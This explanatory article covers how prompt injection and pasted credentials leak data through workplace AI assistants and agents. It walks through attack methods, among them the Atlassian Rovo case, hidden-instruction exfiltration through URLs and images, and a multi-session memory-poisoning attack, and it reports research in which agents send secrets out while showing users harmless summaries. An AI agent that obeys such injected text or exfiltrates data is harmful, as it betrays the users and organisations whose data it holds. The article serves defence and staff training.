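# Prompt injection and pasted credentials: how AI tools at work leak data, and what staff training can prevent

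## What are prompt injection and accidental credential disclosure?

Prompt injection and accidental credential disclosure are two ways data leaves an organisation through the AI tools its staff use. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Accidental credential disclosure happens when an employee, or a program working for the employee, mistakenly puts a password or similar secret into a request to the model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use one, as do the assistants in much email, document and programming software.

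Security practitioners rank both problems high. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications. Sensitive information disclosure, a wider category that includes credentials typed in by accident, is second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

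### What a workplace assistant reads

Suppose a company has connected an assistant to its email and shared files, and an employee asks which supplier contracts expire this quarter. The model receives much more than that question. The prompt is everything the application sends to the model for one response, and in an ordinary workplace assistant it can include:

- the application's own instructions, known as the system prompt. The developer writes these in everyday language, and the application usually places them ahead of the rest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant;
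- the user's text, which covers the question, earlier messages in the conversation and any files the user attached;
- retrieved documents, in this case passages from the contracts;
- tool results, such as the entries that came back from a calendar search.

The context is all the text the model can read at a given moment, from whatever source. It grows during a long task as new results arrive.

Employees rarely see retrieval happen. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls it "quite a simple trick": the application searches for document fragments relevant to the user's question, joins them to the question and sends everything as one prompt. The search software chooses the documents, and somebody other than the employee may have written them.

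### From assistant to agent

An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as reading files, opening web pages or sending messages. Unlike an assistant that only answers questions, an agent can email a wrong answer to a customer. Agents are increasingly able to browse the web, retrieve information and take actions for a user, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

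The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out the actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. For example, an employee might ask an agent to find a supplier's last invoice and forward it to the accounts department. The agent receives the system prompt and the employee's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and may write out reasoning about the next step. The model then produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to give it, such as the email search and the supplier's name. The software runs the search and adds the emails it returns to the context. The loop then starts again, and the model reads those emails.

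Whoever wrote those emails has therefore written part of what the model reads before its next tool call. Wang and colleagues classify an agent's system prompt and the user's text as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. They classify retrieved documents as "partially trusted" because most researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the database, but a few do not. A company's shared drive probably deserves that caution, since many of the CVs, invoices and contracts on it come from outsiders.

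Markers separate these inputs within a single context, but the model processes them all as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

### Passwords, API keys and access tokens

A credential, or secret, is a string that grants access to a system. The common types differ in what they let the holder do.

- A password lets its holder log in as a particular person and do whatever that person's account allows. Many services also ask for a second proof, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone may not be enough.
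- An API key identifies a program to a service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another.) Whoever holds the key can usually act as its owner, which may mean reading a customer database or running up charges on the owner's account. There is seldom a second proof, because the key exists so that software can connect with no person present. Many keys work until somebody cancels them.
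- An access token is a string that a service issues after a login or an approval, so that a program can act for a user without knowing the password. It often covers only certain actions for a limited time, for example reading one calendar for an hour. Within those limits it generally works for anyone who has a copy. Some tokens that developers create for their own scripts last for months.
- A private key is the secret half of a matched pair, and its holder can log in to any server that accepts the public half.

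A copied credential works as well as the original, and nothing appears to be missing because the owner still has the original. The remedy is rotation, which means replacing the credential with a new one and cancelling the old one. Until then, the harm a thief can do depends on what the credential gives access to, so a stolen key that can only read one folder is much less serious than a stolen administrator's password.

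### Prompt injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then a well-known OpenAI model, to translate text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 did. It still output the taunt after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

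The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed calling it prompt injection. Companies were already selling software that worked by attaching a customer's text to a prewritten prompt. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users quickly got it to post a threat to overthrow the president and to reveal its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work.

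Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor typed a piece of SQL, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their design at the time.

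David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that comparing the two is risky. He says a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Because the model has no built-in distinction between commands and data to enforce, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can get to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

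The important form for leaks at work is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in content the model reads while working, such as an email, document or web page. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the software, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV. NIST notes that these attacks come from a third party and often harm the user.

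The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. In one of Willison's examples, an injection makes a translation app talk like a pirate, which is harmless. But if an assistant can search and send email, an outsider could send a message telling it to find the latest sales figures and forward them. This kind of theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the combination Willison (2025) warns against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

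The underlying fault can affect a chatbot's answers even without an attacker. In June 2024, a demonstration chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil. Its developer had loaded it with the documentation for one of Willison's programs, and the release notes included a sample command for making a model pretend to be a witty gerbil. The chatbot's search method always returned the closest match, however poor, and for this question it returned the text containing that command. Willison classed the episode as an accidental indirect prompt injection.

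Organisations define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and treats them as a type of social engineering. NIST also recognises a direct form, in which the user is the attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's description covers even a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An estimate of how common prompt injection is means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

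### Jailbreaking

In jailbreaking, the user tries to defeat the safety filters inside the model, for instance to get instructions it would normally refuse to give. The most common harm is an embarrassing screenshot. People often call this prompt injection too, a mistake so common by March 2024 that Willison doubted he could correct it. By his test, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

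Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. Jailbreaking techniques can also help an attacker get past defences against injection.

Employers have good reason to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. An employee who jailbreaks the company's assistant is deliberately breaking a rule, which a conduct policy can address, but prompt injection can affect an employee who has followed every rule. The difference also matters when an employer buys protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaking attempts may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email asking for the sales figures.

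### Accidental credential disclosure

Accidental credential disclosure happens when an authorised person or tool puts a credential into a prompt without intending to disclose it. A developer might paste in a settings file to ask why a program will not start, forgetting that the file contains an API key. A coding agent can also bring the key into its context by opening the file during a task, and the developer may never find out.

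Nothing has malfunctioned in either case. The user had permission to use the assistant, and the application sent the prompt to its usual destination. OWASP's category of sensitive information disclosure is broader and also covers personal and financial data. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the category includes a later stage, when the data appears in interactions with users. It is safer to treat a credential as disclosed once it enters the prompt, because from then on the owner cannot be sure who has a copy. That depends on which companies handle the prompt and what they store.

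### The two side by side

| | Prompt injection | Accidental credential disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the mistake? | Usually not the user. The model follows text it should have treated as data, in an application whose designers left that possible. | An authorised user, or a tool working for one. |
| Is an attacker needed at the time? | Yes, though the attacker may have planted the text earlier and need not be present. | No. An attacker matters only if one later obtains the credential. |
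| What leaks? | Anything the application can reach, including emails, files and credentials. | The credential, and potentially whatever it unlocks. |
| Who could notice? | Security staff who watch the agent's actions. The user may see nothing odd. | The person who pasted it, or software that scans prompts for secrets. |
| What stops the harm afterwards? | Closing the route the data took and rotating any exposed credentials. Nobody can recall a document that has gone. | Rotation, which makes the leaked string useless. It does not undo what a thief has already done with it. |

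In both cases, data enters an AI tool's context and then leaks out of it. In prompt injection, the agent sends the data out with its own tools, on an attacker's instruction. After an accidental disclosure, the data may leak through a stored copy of the conversation or through a person who can read one.

Prompt injection is an attack on a system, whereas accidental credential disclosure is a mistake by an authorised user or tool. Attackers adapt, and David C expects most to need several attempts, so he advises logging failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack. A developer who pastes a key isn't trying to get around a safeguard, so a simple reminder or filter is more likely to work than it would be against an attacker.

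Public records also reflect the two problems unequally. Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if the list had been ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to the effort security teams put into stopping it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' fears about sensitive information disclosure closely match recorded incidents.

One incident can involve both. A key that an employee pastes into a conversation stays in the context while the agent reads web pages and emails, and an injection in any of those could make the agent send the key out. In an October 2025 statement that Willison reproduces, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, listed credentials among the data attackers might try to extract through prompt injection.

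## How does prompt injection make an assistant leak data?

An assistant leaks data through prompt injection only if the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction and the application gives it a way to send data out. Because of how models process text, it is hard to guarantee that they won't follow such an instruction. How the employer sets up the application determines what data they can then reach and send.

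### Why a model follows the wrong instructions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Everything the application sends is "glued together", as Willison puts it, into one sequence of tokens. Tags give each part of the sequence a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model's own answers and reasoning have tags too.

Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model is supposed to treat tool results as information, not as instructions. However, the tags that mark the roles are only tokens in the sequence. In a basic agent, no other software checks that the model has followed these rules before its next tool call runs.

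Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, concluded from tests that models identify the source of a passage largely from how it reads, and much less from its tag. Through this role confusion, as they call it, a sentence on a web page that is phrased like an employee's request can gain some of the authority of a real one.

As evidence, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a token's role from the long list of numbers a model uses to represent it. They trained it on ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in every tag in turn so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag, not the words. They then applied it to 200 real conversations, using four models. When they gave the users' messages the tag for tool results, the classifier still put the probability that these were user text at 76–88%, and the probability that they were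 tool results at 20% at most.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this matters for leaks. They had an agent summarise a web page containing a command to send out a file. The command was always the same, but they wrote 212 versions of the text around it. They grouped the 1,000 attempts by how strongly the classifier rated the command as user text. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The classifier used only the model's processing of the page, before the model had written anything.

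Because the command never changed, its content cannot explain the difference. The surrounding text might have influenced the model in some other way, but the relationship held after Ye and colleagues accounted for the text's claimed role. A bigger limitation is that all four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ye and colleagues left larger models to future work.

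Training does protect models against familiar attacks. In another of the paper's tests, an agent read a web page containing an ordinary injected command to upload a file of secrets. Most models followed the command no more than 2% of the time, although gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, did so 26% of the time. With a less familiar kind of injection, every model followed the command in 56–70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised common attacks without learning to distinguish a tool's text from a user's.

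Tags are also unreliable for the application's own instructions. The later text appeared, the less strongly the classifier identified it as part of the system prompt, with or without system tags. This may be why models give less weight to long system prompts. A company that puts a security warning at the end of a long prompt may get less protection than it expects. Wang and colleagues describe a related effect, in which injected text draws the model's attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens) away from the system prompt.

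### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, but that doesn't mean they can do the same for prompt injection. The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. If a visitor types SQL into a surname box, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname instead of running it as a command. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

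A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, mark the data as data, or scan the data for attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He has met many web security specialists who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

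He advises planning for injections that succeed. If an agent acts on untrusted text, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation could not tolerate that, he suggests a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL, when many websites came to depend on it before their owners had dealt with the risk of injection, and about a decade of break-ins followed.

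The role-confusion results slightly qualify David C's claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data. The classifier could learn the roles only because tags leave some trace inside the model, but that trace is weaker than the effect of style, which the attacker controls. Ye and colleagues treat how to separate roles reliably as an open research question, and David C doubts that a complete fix will ever come, so neither offers a fix that employers can install today.

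### Direct and indirect injection

The data an injection can steal depends partly on whose access the model is using. In a direct injection, the attacker uses their own account and can usually extract only information the application was not meant to show, such as its system prompt. In an indirect injection, the model acts with the access of the employee using it, so an outsider with no account can reach that employee's files.

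*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. It showed that an attacker could target a model remotely by placing text where an application was likely to retrieve it. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. For example, when a user opened a web page beside Bing Chat, hidden instructions on the page could steer the chatbot. They showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeeded.

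The paper sorts the ways of delivering an injection roughly as follows:

- The attacker leaves the text somewhere and waits for an application to retrieve it. It could be on a website, in a social media post, in shared program code or in a document collection.
- The attacker sends the text, for instance in an email to somebody whose assistant reads incoming mail.
- The attacker gets the user to carry it. Someone may copy a passage from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing that the passage contains instructions.

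Pasted text falls between the two categories. It enters through the chat box, like a direct injection, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim.

Many chat applications fetch the title and description of any web address that appears in a conversation to show a preview. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out that this text can enter the assistant's context even though the user never asked to read the page. They call this implicit prompt injection and treat it as a type of indirect prompt injection.

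Research has followed the shift towards agents. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 studied indirect injection and 17 studied direct injection.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Theft requires all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control) and a way to send data out. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted content, an attacker cannot get instructions to the model, and if it cannot send data out, the data never reaches the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft even if the model is completely fooled, but it also limits what the agent can do for the employer and may leave other harms possible.

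| Condition removed | What the employer gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answers based on company files or email | An injection can make the agent post, buy or delete something |
| Untrusted content | Help with outside email, web pages and strangers' documents | The agent can still make its own mistakes, or a user can misuse it |
| A way to send data out | Sending messages or opening web pages freely | An injection can falsify a summary or change internal records |

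Much of the research on prompt injection covers harms other than data theft. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 30 of the 37 attack papers studied ways to make a system do or say the wrong thing, and only four studied attacks on confidential data. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV wants an interview, and the attack can work without any data leaving the recruiter's software. Greshake and colleagues also listed fraud, the spread of malicious software, biased search summaries and attacks that make an assistant unusable.

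Meta's proposed "Agents Rule of Two" tries to cover more of these harms. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* reports that it widens the third condition to include changing state, such as by altering a file or a booking. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of the three properties in one session. The rule therefore treats an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things as safe if it has no private data, but Willison soon pointed out that such an agent can still do damage.

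If the only concern is data theft, Willison thinks the easiest condition to remove is generally the assistant's ability to send data out. Companies often buy an assistant to work with private data, and untrusted content is hard to exclude because it arrives by so many routes, including ordinary email. He also notes that vendors usually fixed reported leaks by closing the route the data had taken.

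An employer may not notice that an agent meets all three conditions, because they can come from separate tools. One connector gives access to the company's files, another reads web pages and a third sends email. Each may look reasonable to the person who approves it. A single connector can also meet all three. Willison's example is one for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. That connector could read public comments by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

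### The Atlassian Rovo case

Atlassian sells Jira, in which teams track their work as "tickets", and Confluence, in which they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, works across both and can also use other companies' apps that a customer connects. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, which the AI security firm published on 5 August 2026, shows how an injection could make Rovo send out the contents of both products. The attack goes like this:

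1. An employee uploads a document to Rovo, perhaps after finding it online. It looks like a guide to managing a backlog of tickets, but it contains concealed instructions.
2. The employee asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets.
3. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. The results now sit in the same context as the concealed instructions.
4. The model follows those instructions. It takes the address of the attacker's website, adds text from the tickets and documents to the end, and calls the tool that opens web pages.
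5. The attacker's server logs the full address of the page that Rovo requested, as web servers normally do. The attacker reads the stolen text in the log.

The request carries the data in its web address. Web addresses often contain extra text, such as the words someone typed into a search engine, so the data leaks even if the page displays nothing. Rovo does not ask the employee to approve the request. An employee who returns to the chat later finds suggested updates to the tickets but no trace of the leak.

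All three of Willison's conditions were present. Rovo had access to private tickets and documents, the uploaded file was untrusted content, and the page-opening tool could send data out. The hidden instructions could also have arrived in, for example, a customer's support ticket.

PromptArmor found that an administrator could not prevent this attack by turning off Rovo's web search. The setting removed the search function but left in place the separate tool that Rovo used to open search results. That tool would open any address, including one that the model had just put together.

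Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, an undated help page for administrators, describes two settings, both on by default. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for information. On that description, an administrator worried about leaks through web pages would need to turn off web access, because turning off web search alone still lets Rovo open pages. According to the help page, connected tools use different settings and may keep working even with web access off.

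PromptArmor called the attack "zero-click", meaning that it needs no action from the victim. The Hacker News (2026) disputed the label, because the employee has to give Rovo the file and then ask for something. The objection is fair, though it matters less if the instructions arrive in a support ticket that the employee never opened. PromptArmor is the only source for the finding about web search. The firm told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and said in August that Rovo was still vulnerable. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and neither it nor PromptArmor reported any use of the technique against a real organisation.

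A second security firm, Varonis, found a different flaw in Rovo, which Atlassian fixed on 8 July. The attacker's instructions came in a link that opened Rovo with the prompt already filled in, so the victim had to click once. According to The Hacker News, the demonstration extracted a private API key from a Confluence page. Neither flaw let Rovo read anything the victim was not already allowed to read, but an employee with wide permissions can have access to a large part of the company's records.

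### How the data gets out

Page opening is only one kind of outlet. Willison considers the possibilities "almost limitless", but most fall into a few groups:

- Links. The assistant's answer includes a link whose address contains the data, and the data leaves when the user clicks.
- Images. An application that displays an image in an answer first has to request it from a server, and the address can carry data in the same way. The user need only view the answer. PromptArmor noted that Rovo displays images like this, but it did not demonstrate a full attack by that route.
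- Page fetches. The agent requests a web page itself, as Rovo did.
- Messages. The agent sends an email, or posts a reply where the attacker can see it. Willison describes a connector that could post replies to public issues, the comment threads in which outsiders report problems.
- Other tool calls. The agent submits a form, uploads a file or publishes a change to some code.

A route for leaking data can be hard to spot when the function looks harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent send emails without approval to its own user, who already owned the data. Willison explains that these emails could contain images from outside sites, so data could leave when the user opened the message.

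Many of these functions appear only to retrieve information. But opening a page or loading an image also sends a request, and the model may have chosen part of that request. An administrator who reviews only the functions labelled "send" or "share" will miss the ones that work this way.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at the online marketplace eBay measured how often an injected instruction produced an outgoing request, and whether the user could have known. They built an agent that automatically fetched any web page a user mentioned, and gave it a tool for making web requests. It ran on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. They put invented sensitive data, such as a fake API key, into the agent's context. In every run, the user asked only for a summary of a page.

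The page contained an instruction to send the sensitive data to a server that the researchers controlled. They placed the instruction in the title, the hidden description, the body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and how they requested the data. They ran each of the 16 resulting set-ups 30 times.

Lan and colleagues put the probability of an outgoing request to their server at about 0.89, and counted such requests in 423 of 480 runs (88%). With the simplest instructions, the agent made the request in every run, or nearly every run, for all four positions of the text on the page. They also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the server, so the injected instructions had caused the requests.

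In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked harmless. It gave the user a summary, and the data left only through the web request. A safety check or an employee reading only that answer would have missed the attack. The researchers detected the leaks by recording network traffic.

The figure of 0.89 comes from a test that Lan and colleagues say they set up in the attacker's favour, so it does not estimate the risk in an ordinary office. The sensitive data was already in the context, so the agent did not have to search for it, and the system prompt did little except explain how to use the tool. They tested one small model, with no defences in the main experiment.

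They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they did not test any. Ye and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this for simple attacks, since most of the models they tested almost always ignored an ordinary injected command. The two experiments used different agents and instructions, so they cannot establish how much model size matters.

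The finding about harmless answers probably applies more widely than the success rate, because an agent's tool calls and final answer are separate outputs. A model can send data to a stranger and still write a good summary. Rovo behaved the same way in PromptArmor's demonstration, where the employee received sensible suggestions for organising the tickets.

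## How often does prompt injection succeed, and do criminals use it?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from almost zero to more than half of attempts, and the same model can get both results in different tests. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that the attack can extract data from commercial products. There is much less public evidence that criminals have done the same, although trade publications reported in 2026 that attackers were planting instructions for AI agents and that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

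### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on the agent's task, what the researchers counted as success, whether the attacker could adapt, and how many attempts the attacker had.

The success rate of prompt injection varies with the agent's task, which determines what the agent reads and which tools it can use. Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and risks. In a coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, according to VentureBeat. When the model instead operated a computer through its windows and buttons, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

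The success rate depends just as much on what counts as success. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested agents that keep a memory between conversations, recording separately whether the attacker's email address entered the memory and whether the agent later sent an email to it. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the address entered the memory in all ten runs, but the agent sent the email in only one. A company worried about theft will care more about the emails, though an instruction left in memory could still cause a leak later.

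In the simplest tests, researchers run the same fixed list of known attacks against every model, which makes the tests easy to repeat. But developers may have trained their models on similar examples, and small changes to the attacks can greatly alter the result. Freestone's *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which an agent using GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time, and 47% after the researchers strengthened the attacks. An adaptive attacker revises an attack after seeing it fail, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do.

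### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A low success rate can still be a problem if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance is about 10% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 500. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in testing against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk.

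The formula can be badly wrong, though, because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported how often an adaptive attack program succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The last column below gives the formula's result, based on the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
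| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The most likely explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average would be 1%. After 100 attempts at every task, the attacker would have succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks, or 43% of all tasks, compared with the 63% that the formula gives using the average. An attacker who has failed 50 times on a task is probably facing one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. Whenever the odds vary between tasks, using the average in the formula overstates how many tasks will be successfully attacked after repeated attempts.

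An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher overall chance of success. But outside a test, each failed attempt also gives security staff another opportunity to notice and block the attacker.

An attacker can also try once against many people. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes whose owners ask an agent for a summary. If each agent had a 1% chance of following the email's instructions, the attacker would succeed ten times on average. The average would be the same if the attempts were not independent, but the successes could then cluster. If a thousand employees use the same assistant with the same settings, a given email might fail against nearly all of them, or it might cause a large share of them to leak data on the same morning.

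### Results for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives detailed figures for several kinds of work, but they are one version old. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The security company Gray Swan built a fixed benchmark for prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. Gray Swan had run public competitions in which people tried to inject instructions into leading models. It selected 1,804 attacks from the entries that worked well across different models, and arranged them into 37 scenarios. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments.

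A single prompt injection attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. Most successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen. The success rate with 15 attempts was 4.1% for that kind of task, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. Among other developers' models in the same test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

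The test conditions differed somewhat between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but with Anthropic's general filters for dangerous requests. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse.

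Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also tested coding and computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks by trial and error with some human help. For web browsing, it used attacks developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the last column are programs that check tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, another program also blocked risky actions.

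| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per task | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 tasks |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 tasks |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 tasks |
| Web browser, prepared attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 tasks |

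The two coding rows cover the same model and the same 40 tasks. The success rate was about six times as high with the stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. A company that had seen only the fixed benchmark would have estimated the risk in coding at a fraction of one per cent.

But the coding figures mostly describe an older model. Fable 5.1 runs behind filters for requests related to hacking or biological weapons, and when a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself and resisted the attack every time. In the test with the stronger attacker, it also resisted in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself.

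Those zeros are encouraging, but they cover only the requests that the filter sent to Fable 5.1, so they don't show how it would have handled the others. The combined rate is the relevant one for an employer, who buys the whole product, including the older model behind the filter.

Anthropic describes the conditions for the Shade tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker could practise on the same tasks used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A criminal would not normally know how the target had set up its agent, and would risk detection by trying so often. In the coding tests, however, the attacker was weaker in one way. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it could not learn from Fable 5.1's responses, whereas a criminal with access to the current model could.

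In the browser tests, the 29 successes in 1,100 attempts all came from ten of the 110 scenarios. The formula doesn't account for this clustering. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Prompt injection success rates for one kind of work are a poor guide to the rates for another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding but did badly against attacks in computer use, while Fable 5.1 had the opposite pattern. Anthropic changed its attackers and its filters between the two system cards, so these results don't show that Claude models became worse at resisting attacks in coding.

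TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low success rates for attacks made directly through chat in OpenAI's tests, and higher rates for attacks that came through tools or outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for leaks at work, and a vendor that quotes only its result for direct attacks omits them.

### How an empty document store hid the risk

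A success rate of zero can mean that the attack never took place. Leong first screened 21 models with ten runs each, and none of the 210 runs ended in theft because the document store was empty. He had told each agent to look up the company's compliance rules there, so no model read any text written by an attacker. The result had made leading models seem safe from the attack he was studying.

The full attack takes place over four separate conversations:

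1. The agent looks up the company's rules, finds a planted document that resembles a compliance notice, and saves its instruction to memory.
2. The agent does an unrelated, harmless task.
3. It does another. By now the text of the first conversation has gone from its context, and only the memory remains.
4. The user asks for a draft of a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address.

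After Leong put documents in the store, three Gemini models that had looked safe leaked. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in one of ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in five and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in all ten. In the complete set of runs from October 2026, 18 of 29 models leaked at least once, and seven of those leaked in at least nine of ten runs.

Leong had to repeat that larger set because of a second fault, a bug that made the memory tool discard the attacker's instruction and keep only a label. The agent therefore had nothing harmful to recall in the last conversation. With the bug fixed, GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten runs. When he put the bug back on the same day, the model leaked in none.

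Even in the corrected runs, some of the zeros were misleading. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was usually in their memory. This was mostly because they had little opportunity to leak. The user in the test had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it, and these models sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong gave them the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five of 20 and Haiku 4.5 in six of 20.

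Small samples also make measured success rates less certain. Leong calculates that when no attacks succeed in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, and that after 40 runs without a success it could be as high as 9%. A supplier's report that an assistant "passed" ten injection tests is therefore weak evidence that it resists injection.

Leong proposes that, at minimum, such tests should let the agent retrieve the malicious document by the same route it would use in a real attack. Anthropic's browser test meets a version of this standard because it uses environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Buyers can ask a supplier in how many runs the agent read the planted text, and whether it then had both a reason and a tool to send information out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its alignment tests: an absence of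 observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

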